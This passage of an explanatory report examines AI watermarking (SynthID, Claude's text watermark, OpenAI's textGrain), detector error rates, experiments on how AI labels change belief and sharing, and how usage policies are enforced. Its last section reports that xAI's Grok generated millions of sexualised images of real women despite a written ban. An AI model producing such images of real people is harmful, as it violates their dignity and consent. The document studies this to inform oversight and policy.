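Slightly changing the brightness of a few pixels doesn't alter what a picture shows, so an image usually has much more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses on all its AI-generated images. A neural network called an encoder makes small changes to the finished picture, and a second network, the decoder, checks for them. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator. By 2025 the company had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

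The designers wanted the mark to be invisible, to survive everyday changes such as compression, and to carry a short hidden message, called a payload. They had to compromise among these aims because a stronger mark survives more changes but is easier to see, and a longer payload leaves less strength for each part of it. The published version of SynthID-Text has no payload, and its detector returns only a score.

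Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most content shared on the web, including social media posts. A platform with the decoder could then label a picture that had arrived without metadata. In 2025, however, Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers. The paper's results come from SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, and not from the version used on Google's own products. SynthID-O beat rival methods on image quality and robustness at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This is good evidence of efficacy, but Google ran the test itself.

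Other providers have begun to use SynthID. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company adopted it for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. OpenAI pairs the image watermark with Content Credentials, so that one may survive if the other is lost. It also opened a verification tool to the public, so outsiders can test its image watermark much more easily than they could test Google's in 2025.

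### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every new Claude model would watermark all the text it generates. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that the company was responding to new EU transparency rules. Users cannot switch the watermark off. Anthropic said on 14 August that it was applying the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

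Anthropic said that readers would not notice the watermark and that it would have no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers. The company also said the watermark would add no hidden characters or extra tokens and would not identify a user, organisation or chat. It acknowledged that detection would work poorly on short passages and that the watermark would be sparser in factual text and code, where one wrong word can make a sentence false or break a program. Even if Anthropic keeps its promise to watermark "all" text, the watermark could therefore be undetectable in much of it.

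Nemecek and colleagues recount that thousands of people joined the online discussion and some users cancelled their subscriptions. The most prominent complaint was that watermarking would damage generated code. Other users feared that the pattern secretly identified them. Users also contradicted one another, with some calling the mark useless because it was easy to remove and others calling it inescapable.

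Writers also objected that AI companies treat words as interchangeable, an accusation made in 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All*. A good writer would say that "overcast" and "grey" have different effects. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, replies in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that almost every output was already one sample from an enormous number of possible outputs of about equal quality. The model was choosing between "overcast" and "grey" at random before anyone added a watermark. The writers' complaint is a reasonable one about how language models choose words, but it gives little reason to expect watermarked text to be worse.

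The published method puts no information about the user into the text, but Nemecek and colleagues note that a provider could still track users by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matches a text. Outsiders can't tell whether a provider does this, so users have to trust Anthropic's denial. They can check the assurance about hidden characters and extra tokens themselves, and so far checks have supported it.

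Many users also worried about how others would interpret a positive result. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports that small businesses and fiction writers feared the mark would make their work look wholly AI-generated. One user quoted in Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* said they had supplied the instructions, the decisions and "countless refinements", and that Claude was only the tool. Another replied that the only reason to object to the watermark was to lie to people.

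Axios warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could mark them with an AI signature. That is true of translation, because Claude chooses every word of the result. It is probably not true of light proofreading, because only the few words Claude changes can carry the watermark, and Anthropic says these might be too few to detect. The detector is least informative for work between these two cases, since Anthropic says it can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

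### A test on two open models

Anthropic supported its assurance about quality with internal tests, for which it gave no figures, and with Google's earlier research. Google had compared ratings for nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference. The sample was very large, but Google ran the comparison itself, and on Gemini rather than Claude. Outsiders can't repeat it on Claude because they can't get unwatermarked answers from the same model.

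Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two models anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws), and once without it from a different seed. Comparing the first two answers shows what the watermark changes, and comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much the model's writing varies by chance.

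The researchers repeated this design on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. They decided beforehand how small a difference had to be to count as no real change. They measured prose quality partly by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text, and partly by having an AI judge compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers that were unlabeled.

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Gemma | Llama |
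|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose | 5% either way | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Judge's win rate for watermarked prose | 45% to 55% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Watermarked code that passed its tests | within 5 points of unmarked code | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked code that passed its tests | | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | | 59% | 56% |
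| Chance that marked prose outscores unmarked prose | | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code | | 55% | 57% |

The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. Llama's perplexity moved further when only the seed changed, by 1.5%. The AI judge called most pairs a tie. This is fairly strong evidence that the method does not harm ordinary English prose, although a human reader might notice differences that an AI judge misses.

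On code, Gemma's programs passed their tests as often with the watermark as without it, but Llama's pass rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Changing the seed produced no comparable fall, so the loss was probably real. Its range of uncertainty extended just past the five-point limit, so the test could not establish that Llama's code was equally good with the watermark. An earlier study of a different method, which raises the probability of a "green list" of favoured words at every step, had found that watermarking made code less likely to work. The users who complained about code had some basis for concern, although Llama's loss was small.

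Detection was the larger problem. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector missed 61% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and more than 40% at 400. If evidence accumulated at the same steady rate in every text, as the calculation above assumes, the detection rate would have risen from 39% at 200 tokens to about 72% at 400. It was below 60%, probably because some questions leave a model little choice of words however long its answer is.

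For code, the detector did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50% in the last row of the table. The programs were predictable, and 25% to 31% of them were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. They were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. The watermark is more likely to leave no usable trace in code than to spoil it, which is what users had feared.

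These figures measure the method, not Anthropic's product. Anthropic has not disclosed which setting it uses, how strongly it applies the mark, or whether it switches the mark off when the next word is very predictable. The test covered only English prompts and two fairly small models. Its detector simply averaged the scores, although Google has also released a trained detector. Anthropic might detect far more than 39% of 200-token Claude passages with a stronger setting or a better detector, or fewer if Claude is more certain than the tested models about its next word.

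### How much a flag proves

People who see a flag usually want to know how likely it is that the text really has a watermark. The false-positive rate alone can't answer this, because the answer also depends on how common watermarked texts are among those that the detector checks. If b is the share of texts with a watermark, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flag is right is:

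bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The upper part counts the correct flags and the lower part counts all flags. The table applies the 200-token rates from the test on open models (39% detection and 1% false positives) to two collections of 10,000 texts.

| | 10% of texts watermarked | 1% of texts watermarked |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 390 | 39 |
| Unmarked texts | 9,000 | 9,900 |
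| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 81% | 28% |

About four in five of the same detector's flags are correct in the first collection, but most are wrong in the second. A teacher who checks every essay with it when few students have used the watermarked model would mostly accuse innocent people. In either collection, a clean result is weak evidence that a text has no watermark. With 10% of texts watermarked, 610 of the 9,520 unflagged texts have a watermark, so a text that passes still has a 6.4% chance of carrying one, compared with 10% before the check.

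A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more watermarks. In the same simple model, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would lower detection at 200 tokens from 39% to roughly 15%. If 1% of texts were watermarked, about 60% of flags would be correct. With longer passages, a detector can catch more watermarks without raising more false flags, so it is much more useful for a report of several thousand words than for a social media post.

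Even a correct flag shows only that the model chose some of the words. The calculation also treats every text as either watermarked or not, but a person's draft that Claude has partly rewritten falls in between. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts, which are probably common in offices and schools.

### Who can use the text detectors

In August Anthropic said that a detection API, which would let other people's software check text for the mark, would be available "soon". Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* says that the API is now in private preview for eligible organisations. The public checker on that page reads only Content Credentials in files such as images, not text. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text for the watermark.

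By early December 2026, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a test of how often the detector finds Claude's text or wrongly flags a person's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the watermark applies to all text from supported models and that the company will help outsiders detect it. The claim about coverage may well be true, but only the eligible organisations can check it.

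OpenAI has been more open with numbers, but not with access. By 2024 it had built a text watermark but did not release it, partly because even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong flags at its scale. In October 2026 it announced watermarks for ChatGPT's text in the EU. Customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world. OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, in which the key selects among several adjusted sets of word probabilities that average out to the model's original ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

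Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. This is about twice the rate Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text, though on different models and texts. If 1% of texts had the watermark, only about 45% of the texts flagged would actually have it. Text watermarks of this kind can also be weakened or removed, so a missing mark does not prove that a person wrote the text.

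Detection also varies by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured how often the detector found the watermark in the model's answers. The rate ranged from 69.0% in Spanish to 42.2% in Romanian, again with 1% false positives. More AI-written text would therefore go undetected in Romanian than in Spanish, but Romanian writers would be no more likely to be falsely accused. OpenAI raised the rates that had been below 60% by strengthening the watermark in those languages.

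Watermark detectors use a key, which gives them an advantage over detectors that judge a text by its style. Style-based detectors have wrongly flagged non-native English writers at higher rates, probably because a smaller vocabulary makes their prose more predictable. OpenAI withdrew a detector of this type in 2023 for low accuracy. The record of these older tools is a poor guide to how watermark detectors will perform, because watermark detectors don't judge style.

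OpenAI limits access to its text detector to approved research institutions and similar bodies. It names John Thickstun of Cornell University, Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies among its first partners. Their work could provide the kind of outside measurements that are missing for Claude, if they are free to publish unfavourable results.

A provider may keep its detector private because someone who can query it without limit can learn how it works or check whether an attempt to evade it has succeeded. The provider may also want to prevent careless accusations. But a person who has been wrongly accused then has no independent way to challenge the result. A provider can instead limit the number of queries or give approved outsiders access to the exact scores. Researchers have also designed watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but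 that only the provider can create.

### A census of thirteen providers

Public detectors are more common for pictures and sound, and at least one independent test has covered them. In August 2026, after laws in California and the EU began to require detection tools, Indicator and the human rights video organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies. They mainly chose companies with more monthly users than California's threshold of one million. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. It left out Anthropic, which does not generate photorealistic images or video.

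Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The auditors ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector correctly identified every image made by that company's own AI tool. This should be the easiest test for a detector, since the company controls both the generator that adds the mark and the software that looks for it. The auditors ran the tests within weeks of the laws taking effect, so some of the gaps may since have closed. The result also doesn't distinguish a detector that missed one image from one that missed most, so it is better evidence that the detectors were unreliable than of how unreliable they were.

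The missing detectors matter more because each tool generally detects only its own company's marks. OpenAI says its checker is not designed to recognise content from other companies' models and can miss OpenAI's own content if the signal has degraded. A journalist with a suspicious picture of unknown origin would therefore have to try each company's detector. If none of them found anything, the picture could still have come from one of the seven companies without a detector, a generator that adds no watermark, or a camera.

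## What labels do to the people who see them

Studies of how AI labels affect viewers can seem to contradict each other because researchers have measured four different outcomes. Viewers may learn that AI made the content. They may stop believing the claim that comes with it, for example that a bomb has hit a particular building. The content may change their opinion of a policy or a politician less than it would have without the label. And they may decide not to share it. Learning that AI made the content doesn't always lead to the other three outcomes, since people can still find a chatbot's essay convincing or share a fake video as a joke.

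### Noticing and understanding the label

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others with a small banner under the image. Some participants said they had missed the banner at first glance, even though they had only one post to look at.

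Labels on real platforms can be much harder to find. Kuipers (2025) collected 12,315 videos from TikTok and YouTube Shorts for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*. About 3,100 of the YouTube videos had an AI label, but only 25 showed it in the video player, and viewers had to open the description to see the others. YouTube has since moved its labels for realistic AI content onto the videos themselves.

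People who read a label usually believe it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Of the participants told that an expert AI model wrote it, 94.6% believed this. Without a label, 31% thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. A correct label can therefore greatly improve what people know about a text's authorship, but people believe a wrong label nearly as often. When the researchers falsely told some participants that a human policy expert had written the message, 89.3% believed it.

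What people infer from a label depends on its wording. Wittenberg and colleagues tested process labels, which describe how someone made a picture ("AI-generated"), and harm labels, which warn about its content ("Misleading"). Participants found "AI-generated" clearly more helpful for understanding how the image was made. On average, they also said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true, even though "AI-generated" gives no direct information about that. They apparently took AI origin as a sign of falsehood. That was correct for the images in this experiment, but much of the AI content on social media makes no false claim.

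### How much labels reduce belief

Researchers usually report changes in belief in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers differ. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of d standard deviations corresponds to a more intuitive number:

P = Φ(d/√2)

P is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did not see the label believes the claim more strongly than a randomly chosen person who did. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and the √2 appears because the difference between two people's answers varies more than either answer alone. If the label had no effect, P would be 50%.

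Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan ran a similar experiment with 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025 (*Implied Authenticity Effect*). Each participant saw 12 posts, half with AI-made or AI-altered images and half with real photographs, and judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

| Wording of the label | Experiment | Change in belief (95% range) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | −0.14 SD (−0.24 to −0.03) | 54% |
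| "False" | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | −0.23 SD (−0.33 to −0.12) | 56% |
| "Manipulated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | −0.27 SD (−0.37 to −0.16) | 58% |
| Both misleading and AI-generated | Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | −0.34 SD (−0.44 to −0.24) | 59% |
| "AI-generated" | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | −0.27 SD (−0.42 to −0.13) | 58% |
| "Misleading" | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | −0.28 SD (−0.39 to −0.17) | 58% |

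Every label reduced belief, but none came close to eliminating it. In the American experiment, "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-generated". In the German experiment, the two wordings were equally effective, possibly because the small print under "Misleading" also disclosed that AI had made the image. To use the stronger wording, a platform also has to establish that a picture is deceptive, which neither a watermark nor signed metadata can show.

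These results probably overstate the effect the same labels would have in a feed, where people scroll past dozens of posts. Participants also answered within minutes of seeing the label. Wittenberg and colleagues could not tell whether the effect fades over time, or whether people pay less attention after seeing hundreds of labels.

### Arguments written by AI

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion directly by asking participants how strongly they supported a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, showing them a message in favour of it, and asking again. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They chose four issues on which few people have firm views, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, so that the messages had a good chance of persuading people.

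The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points further than those who saw no label, with a 95% range from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about 18% of the messages' average effect (1.73 out of 9.74). It also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

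This is compatible with the results for images. A photograph persuades as evidence that something happened, and it loses most of that value if AI made it. The reasons in an argument are just as good or bad whoever wrote them. A label might matter more for a message that depends on its author's experience, such as a patient's account of a treatment. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal and human. Their label also called the model an "expert", which may have made the messages more convincing than they would be under the plain "AI-generated" label that platforms use.

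Some other experiments have found that AI labels lower people's opinion of a message or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that the argument had less influence. In another experiment in the survey, participants rated the source as less competent when they learned that it was AI, but they were just as willing to use or share its advice.

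### Deepfake confessions

Video is a harder problem because a vivid scene may influence people who know it never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They made a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe and one of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

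| What participants saw | Official (second experiment) | Influencer (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake without a warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake with the warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real recording without a warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real recording wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Recording with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the deepfake raised this share by 76 percentage points compared with the recording with no audible confession, and the warning removed 39 of those points, or about half. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of warned participants who said the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

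The last finding is less irrational than it sounds. The people who called the video fake apparently included some who answered only "maybe yes", and an unsure viewer has some reason to give a confession weight. The characters were also fictional, and in a story a confession usually means the character did it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional framing could explain part of the result. Each percentage in the table is also based on only 34 to 60 people.

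A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), has since found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each in Britain. In the deepfake, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but did not eliminate it, even though the warning appeared on its own for at least five seconds. When the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, the combination still only halved the effect. The case was again fictional, and the warning described the content only as "likely to be false", so viewers still had reason to think it might be true.

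*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports another study, in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. For the person defamed, labeling a deepfake is therefore a poor substitute for removing it.

### Sharing, in surveys and in real feeds

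In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, people's stated willingness to share a post fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other when the post carried a plain "AI-generated" label. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. The three labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI, including "False" and "Manipulated", did reduce willingness to share. Participants were answering a survey question, and they may behave differently on their own accounts.

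Kuipers studied real videos on TikTok and YouTube. On TikTok, videos labelled by their creators tended to have more views than unlabelled ones, with an effect size of 0.11, where 0.1 counts as small. If Kuipers calculated this in the usual way, a random labelled video had more views than a random unlabelled one about 57% of the time. Shares per view did not differ significantly. The differences in likes and comments per view on both platforms, and in views on YouTube, were too small to matter in practice.

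Labels may not have caused even the difference in views. TikTok creators chose whether to label their videos, and those who did may have had more followers or made more eye-catching clips. The labelled and unlabelled videos also differed in content. Kuipers checked 154 unlabelled TikTok videos by hand and found that about half did not need a label, some because they were tutorials about AI tools. TikTok's recommendation system may also have favoured one kind of video for reasons unrelated to the label.

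Kuipers found all the videos through hashtags such as #ai, so many viewers of the unlabelled ones could already tell that AI was involved. On YouTube, hardly anyone can have reacted to labels hidden in the description, and some of the views may date from before YouTube or the creator added the label. Even the near-zero differences do not show that labels have no effect, because other influences could have cancelled out a real effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which labelled content received less engagement, which would give creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

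### Whether unlabelled fakes gain credibility

Researchers use the term "implied authenticity effect" when labels on some AI images make viewers trust unlabelled images more. It resembles the implied truth effect, an older finding that fact-check warnings on some false headlines made the others more believable. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect persists even when participants are told how the labelling works.

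Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. Each participant in the labelled groups saw six AI images, three of them labelled. On a scale from 0 to 100, an "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 9.1 points, while seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 1.9 points. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports an effect in the same direction from two experiments with 11,044 participants in total.

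The German figure combines two kinds of image. Unlabelled AI images gained 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Real photographs gained 2.4 points, which is a benefit if their captions are true. But a real photograph can support a lie, as when someone presents an old flood as today's. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) surveyed 1,354 people using true and false claims, each with either human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling AI images made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images.

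Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many fakes get a label. If c is the share that do, and the German figures apply, the average change in how authentic a fake appears is:

−9.1c + 1.9(1 − c)

The loss for labelled fakes and the gain for unlabelled ones cancel out when about 17% of fakes are labelled. If unlabelled fakes gain only 1.1 points, the break-even share falls to 11%. If 33% of fakes were labelled, the average fake would lose 1.7 to 2.3 points. Science Feedback found labels on 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation it examined, close to the 17% break-even point.

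This calculation is rough because the experiment labelled half of the AI images, and people who see fewer labels may infer less from a missing one. An average also doesn't show that the extra credibility would go to the unlabelled fakes, including those whose makers deliberately avoided marks.

### Whether true claims lose credibility

The evidence for the opposite side effect, that labels make people doubt true claims, is at least as strong. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were more hesitant to believe a true claim when it came with a labelled AI image. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels reduced both belief in posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Wittenberg and colleagues could not have detected an effect on true claims because every post in their experiments was misleading.

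Some of the drop in belief may be justified. A reader who mistook an AI illustration for a news photograph thought the claim had more evidence than it did, and the label corrects that. A fair test would compare the labelled post with the same claim without a picture. If people believe the labelled post less, they have overreacted to the label.

Wrong labels do clearer damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky flagged the real recording of the official as a deepfake, the share of participants who relied on it to judge him guilty fell from 90% to 66%. The drop for the influencer was much smaller, and the difference in average guilt ratings could have been due to chance. A general warning that deepfakes exist also made people less sure of the official's guilt after watching the real recording, but no more likely to think it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings.

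To tell useful scepticism from indiscriminate doubt, researchers can measure discernment, which is belief in true claims minus belief in false ones:

D = B(true) − B(false)

If people rate true posts at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 50, the difference, D, is 20. A label that lowers both ratings by 9 points leaves D at 20. People believe the false posts less, but they are no better at telling them from true ones. If the label instead lowers the rating of false posts by 9 points and that of true posts by 3, D rises to 26.

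### The right to know

Defenders of labels can reply that people are entitled to know when AI made something, whether or not it changes what they believe. A person might want to avoid AI music, support human illustrators or understand what they are looking at. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that users generally value labels and would prefer them on all AI content on social media. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. Participants doubted that labelling would work smoothly in practice but considered it helpful for recognising AI images and avoiding deception.

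If labels are meant to inform readers, they succeeded in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. When the message was labeled, 95% of readers knew that AI had written it, compared with 31% when it wasn't. The labeled message was just as persuasive, but that doesn't count against the label, because readers could weigh the argument knowing where it came from. Wittenberg and colleagues similarly note that the small effect of labels on sharing may be desirable if their purpose is to inform viewers without changing how they engage with a post.

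The argument is good, but it does not support the claim that labels stop misinformation. Rudl (2026) reports in *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht* that the European Commission wants its labelling rules to curb disinformation and increase public trust. Raphael Fischer, a researcher at the Technical University of Dortmund, told Rudl that a label can show whether someone used AI, but not whether the result is correct, fair or reliable.

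A right to know also requires labels that people will see and understand. People won't see a label in a description they don't open, and one as vague as "AI info" can mislead them. Fischer adds that users should not have to learn a new labelling system for every platform. The EU has proposed common icons, but companies may still use their own.

### What to measure under each aim

| Aim of the label | What to measure | Sign of failure |
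|---|---|---|
| Let people know what AI made | Share of viewers who can correctly say how both labelled and unlabelled posts were made | Viewers miss the label, or take a small edit for a complete invention |
| Reduce belief in false claims | Discernment across labelled and unlabelled posts | Belief in true claims falls as much as belief in false ones |
| Limit persuasion or reputational damage | Opinions before and after exposure, with and without the label | Viewers know that AI made the content, but their opinions move just as far |
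| Slow the spread of fakes | Actual shares of the same post, with and without the label | People say they would share less but do not |

The choice of aim also affects which posts need a label. If people have a right to know, all AI content needs one, including harmless illustrations, which exposes more true claims to unwarranted doubt. Only deceptive posts need labels if the aim is to reduce false belief, but then somebody has to decide which posts those are. The European Commission's two aims can also conflict, since a label that made people doubt everything would reduce belief in disinformation but damage trust. To find out whether its rules achieve both, the Commission would need to track belief in true posts as closely as belief in false ones.

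## Usage policies and product restrictions: written bans and what products still do

Usage policies are meant to prevent fakes altogether, whereas labels leave them in circulation and work only if viewers discount them. Prevention protects the person shown in a sexual deepfake much better than a label does, because viewers who know the video is false may still think less of that person. But a written ban has an effect only if engineers and moderators enforce it.

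At the end of 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images on the social network X, even though xAI already had a rule against pornographic depictions of real people. Journalists, campaigners and a national regulator then examined Grok over several months, which is rare for an AI usage policy.

### How a provider enforces a written rule

Enforcement begins in training, when developers give the model examples of forbidden requests and reward it for refusing them. Once the product is running, a filter can check each request before it reaches the model, and another can check the output before the user sees it. If a forbidden image gets through, the provider has to find it through its own searches or user reports. The provider can then delete the image, close the user's account, or tell the police.

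The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) lists the measures the companies said they had before the scandal. (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.) xAI filtered requests and outputs, partly with classifiers that looked for words such as "child". It also checked images against lists of hashes of known abuse images from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This method can detect copies of known images, but not images that Grok has just created. X had rules for posts, a complaints system and a procedure for removing content.

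These measures differ in how much harm they can prevent. A filter that rejects a request stops the picture from being made, while a user report usually comes after someone, often the victim, has seen it.

The wording of a rule also affects how hard it is to enforce. When Bloomberg journalists asked ChatGPT for a sexualised edit in January 2026, it replied that it could not change the clothing of real people into "sexualised attire". To apply that rule, software has to recognise a photograph of a person and the kind of change the user wants. xAI permits more. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Musk has said that Grok should allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans", and xAI's terms mention that it may generate "sexual situations". Grok's filters therefore have to distinguish real people from invented ones, and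 adults from children, in pictures that are supposed to look real.

Consent is even harder to check, because software cannot detect it from a photograph. The Canadian Commissioner observed that the terms did not seem to forbid a sexualised deepfake if the person shown had agreed to it, and neither company had a process for checking. A provider can verify consent, trust the user, or refuse the whole category. Refusing the whole category would inconvenience a swimwear shop editing its own catalogue, but it is the only option that a filter can carry out without outside information.

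### Bans, arrests and removals

Providers often publish the number of accounts they have closed or cases they have passed to the police. In a lawsuit it filed against one of its users in July 2026, xAI said its reports had helped bring about at least 244 arrests over child sexual abuse material, and described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*).

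If the figure is right, those arrests matter, since some of the people concerned might have gone on to abuse children. But the number doesn't show what share of the misuse xAI detected. The number of accounts that a provider closes is:

B = dM + fN

M is the number of accounts that break the rules, and d is the share of them that the provider catches. N is the number of honest accounts, and f is the share of them that the provider closes by mistake. If a company publishes only B, readers don't know the other four quantities. The table uses invented numbers for two consecutive years.

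| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that break the rules | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share that the provider catches | 50% | 25% |
| Correct closures | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistaken closures | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Closures in the published report | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Rule-breakers still active | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The provider could truthfully announce that it had doubled its enforcement, although it caught a smaller share of rule-breakers and six times as many remained active. Conversely, if better filters discouraged people from trying to break the rules, account closures would fall, and a successful year would look like one of weak enforcement. A person who opens a new account after each ban also adds several closures to the total while continuing to break the rules.

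X told the Canadian Commissioner that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. Nobody knows how many such posts concerned Canadians. One group attributes roughly three million sexualised images to Grok. If even 1% of those concerned Canadians, there would have been 30,000, and 126 would be 0.4% of them. This comparison is too harsh on X, because many of the three million images would not meet the legal definitions it was using, and it also removed posts that it found itself. But X's figure does not rule out a removal rate that low.

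A provider can estimate how common misuse is, including misuse nobody has reported, by counting violations in a random sample of its product's output. xAI told the Commissioner that it could not provide a breakdown of harmful deepfakes for Grok's separate app and website because it had no reliable way to produce one. It therefore could not know how well its safeguards worked there.

### How many images Grok made

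People can use Grok through its public account on X, a private chatbot inside X, or a standalone app and website. When someone mentions @Grok in a thread on X, it replies in the same thread for everyone to see. The companies restricted these products on different dates, and outsiders could observe only the public account at scale.

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to images on X that let users edit them with Grok, including those posted by other people. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many users asked Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis.

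Three estimates of the number of sexualised images appeared in January. The table converts each to an hourly rate.

| Who made the estimate | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images | Total | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% | about 161,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues, The New York Times | 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million | about 8,300 |
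| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million | about 11,400 |

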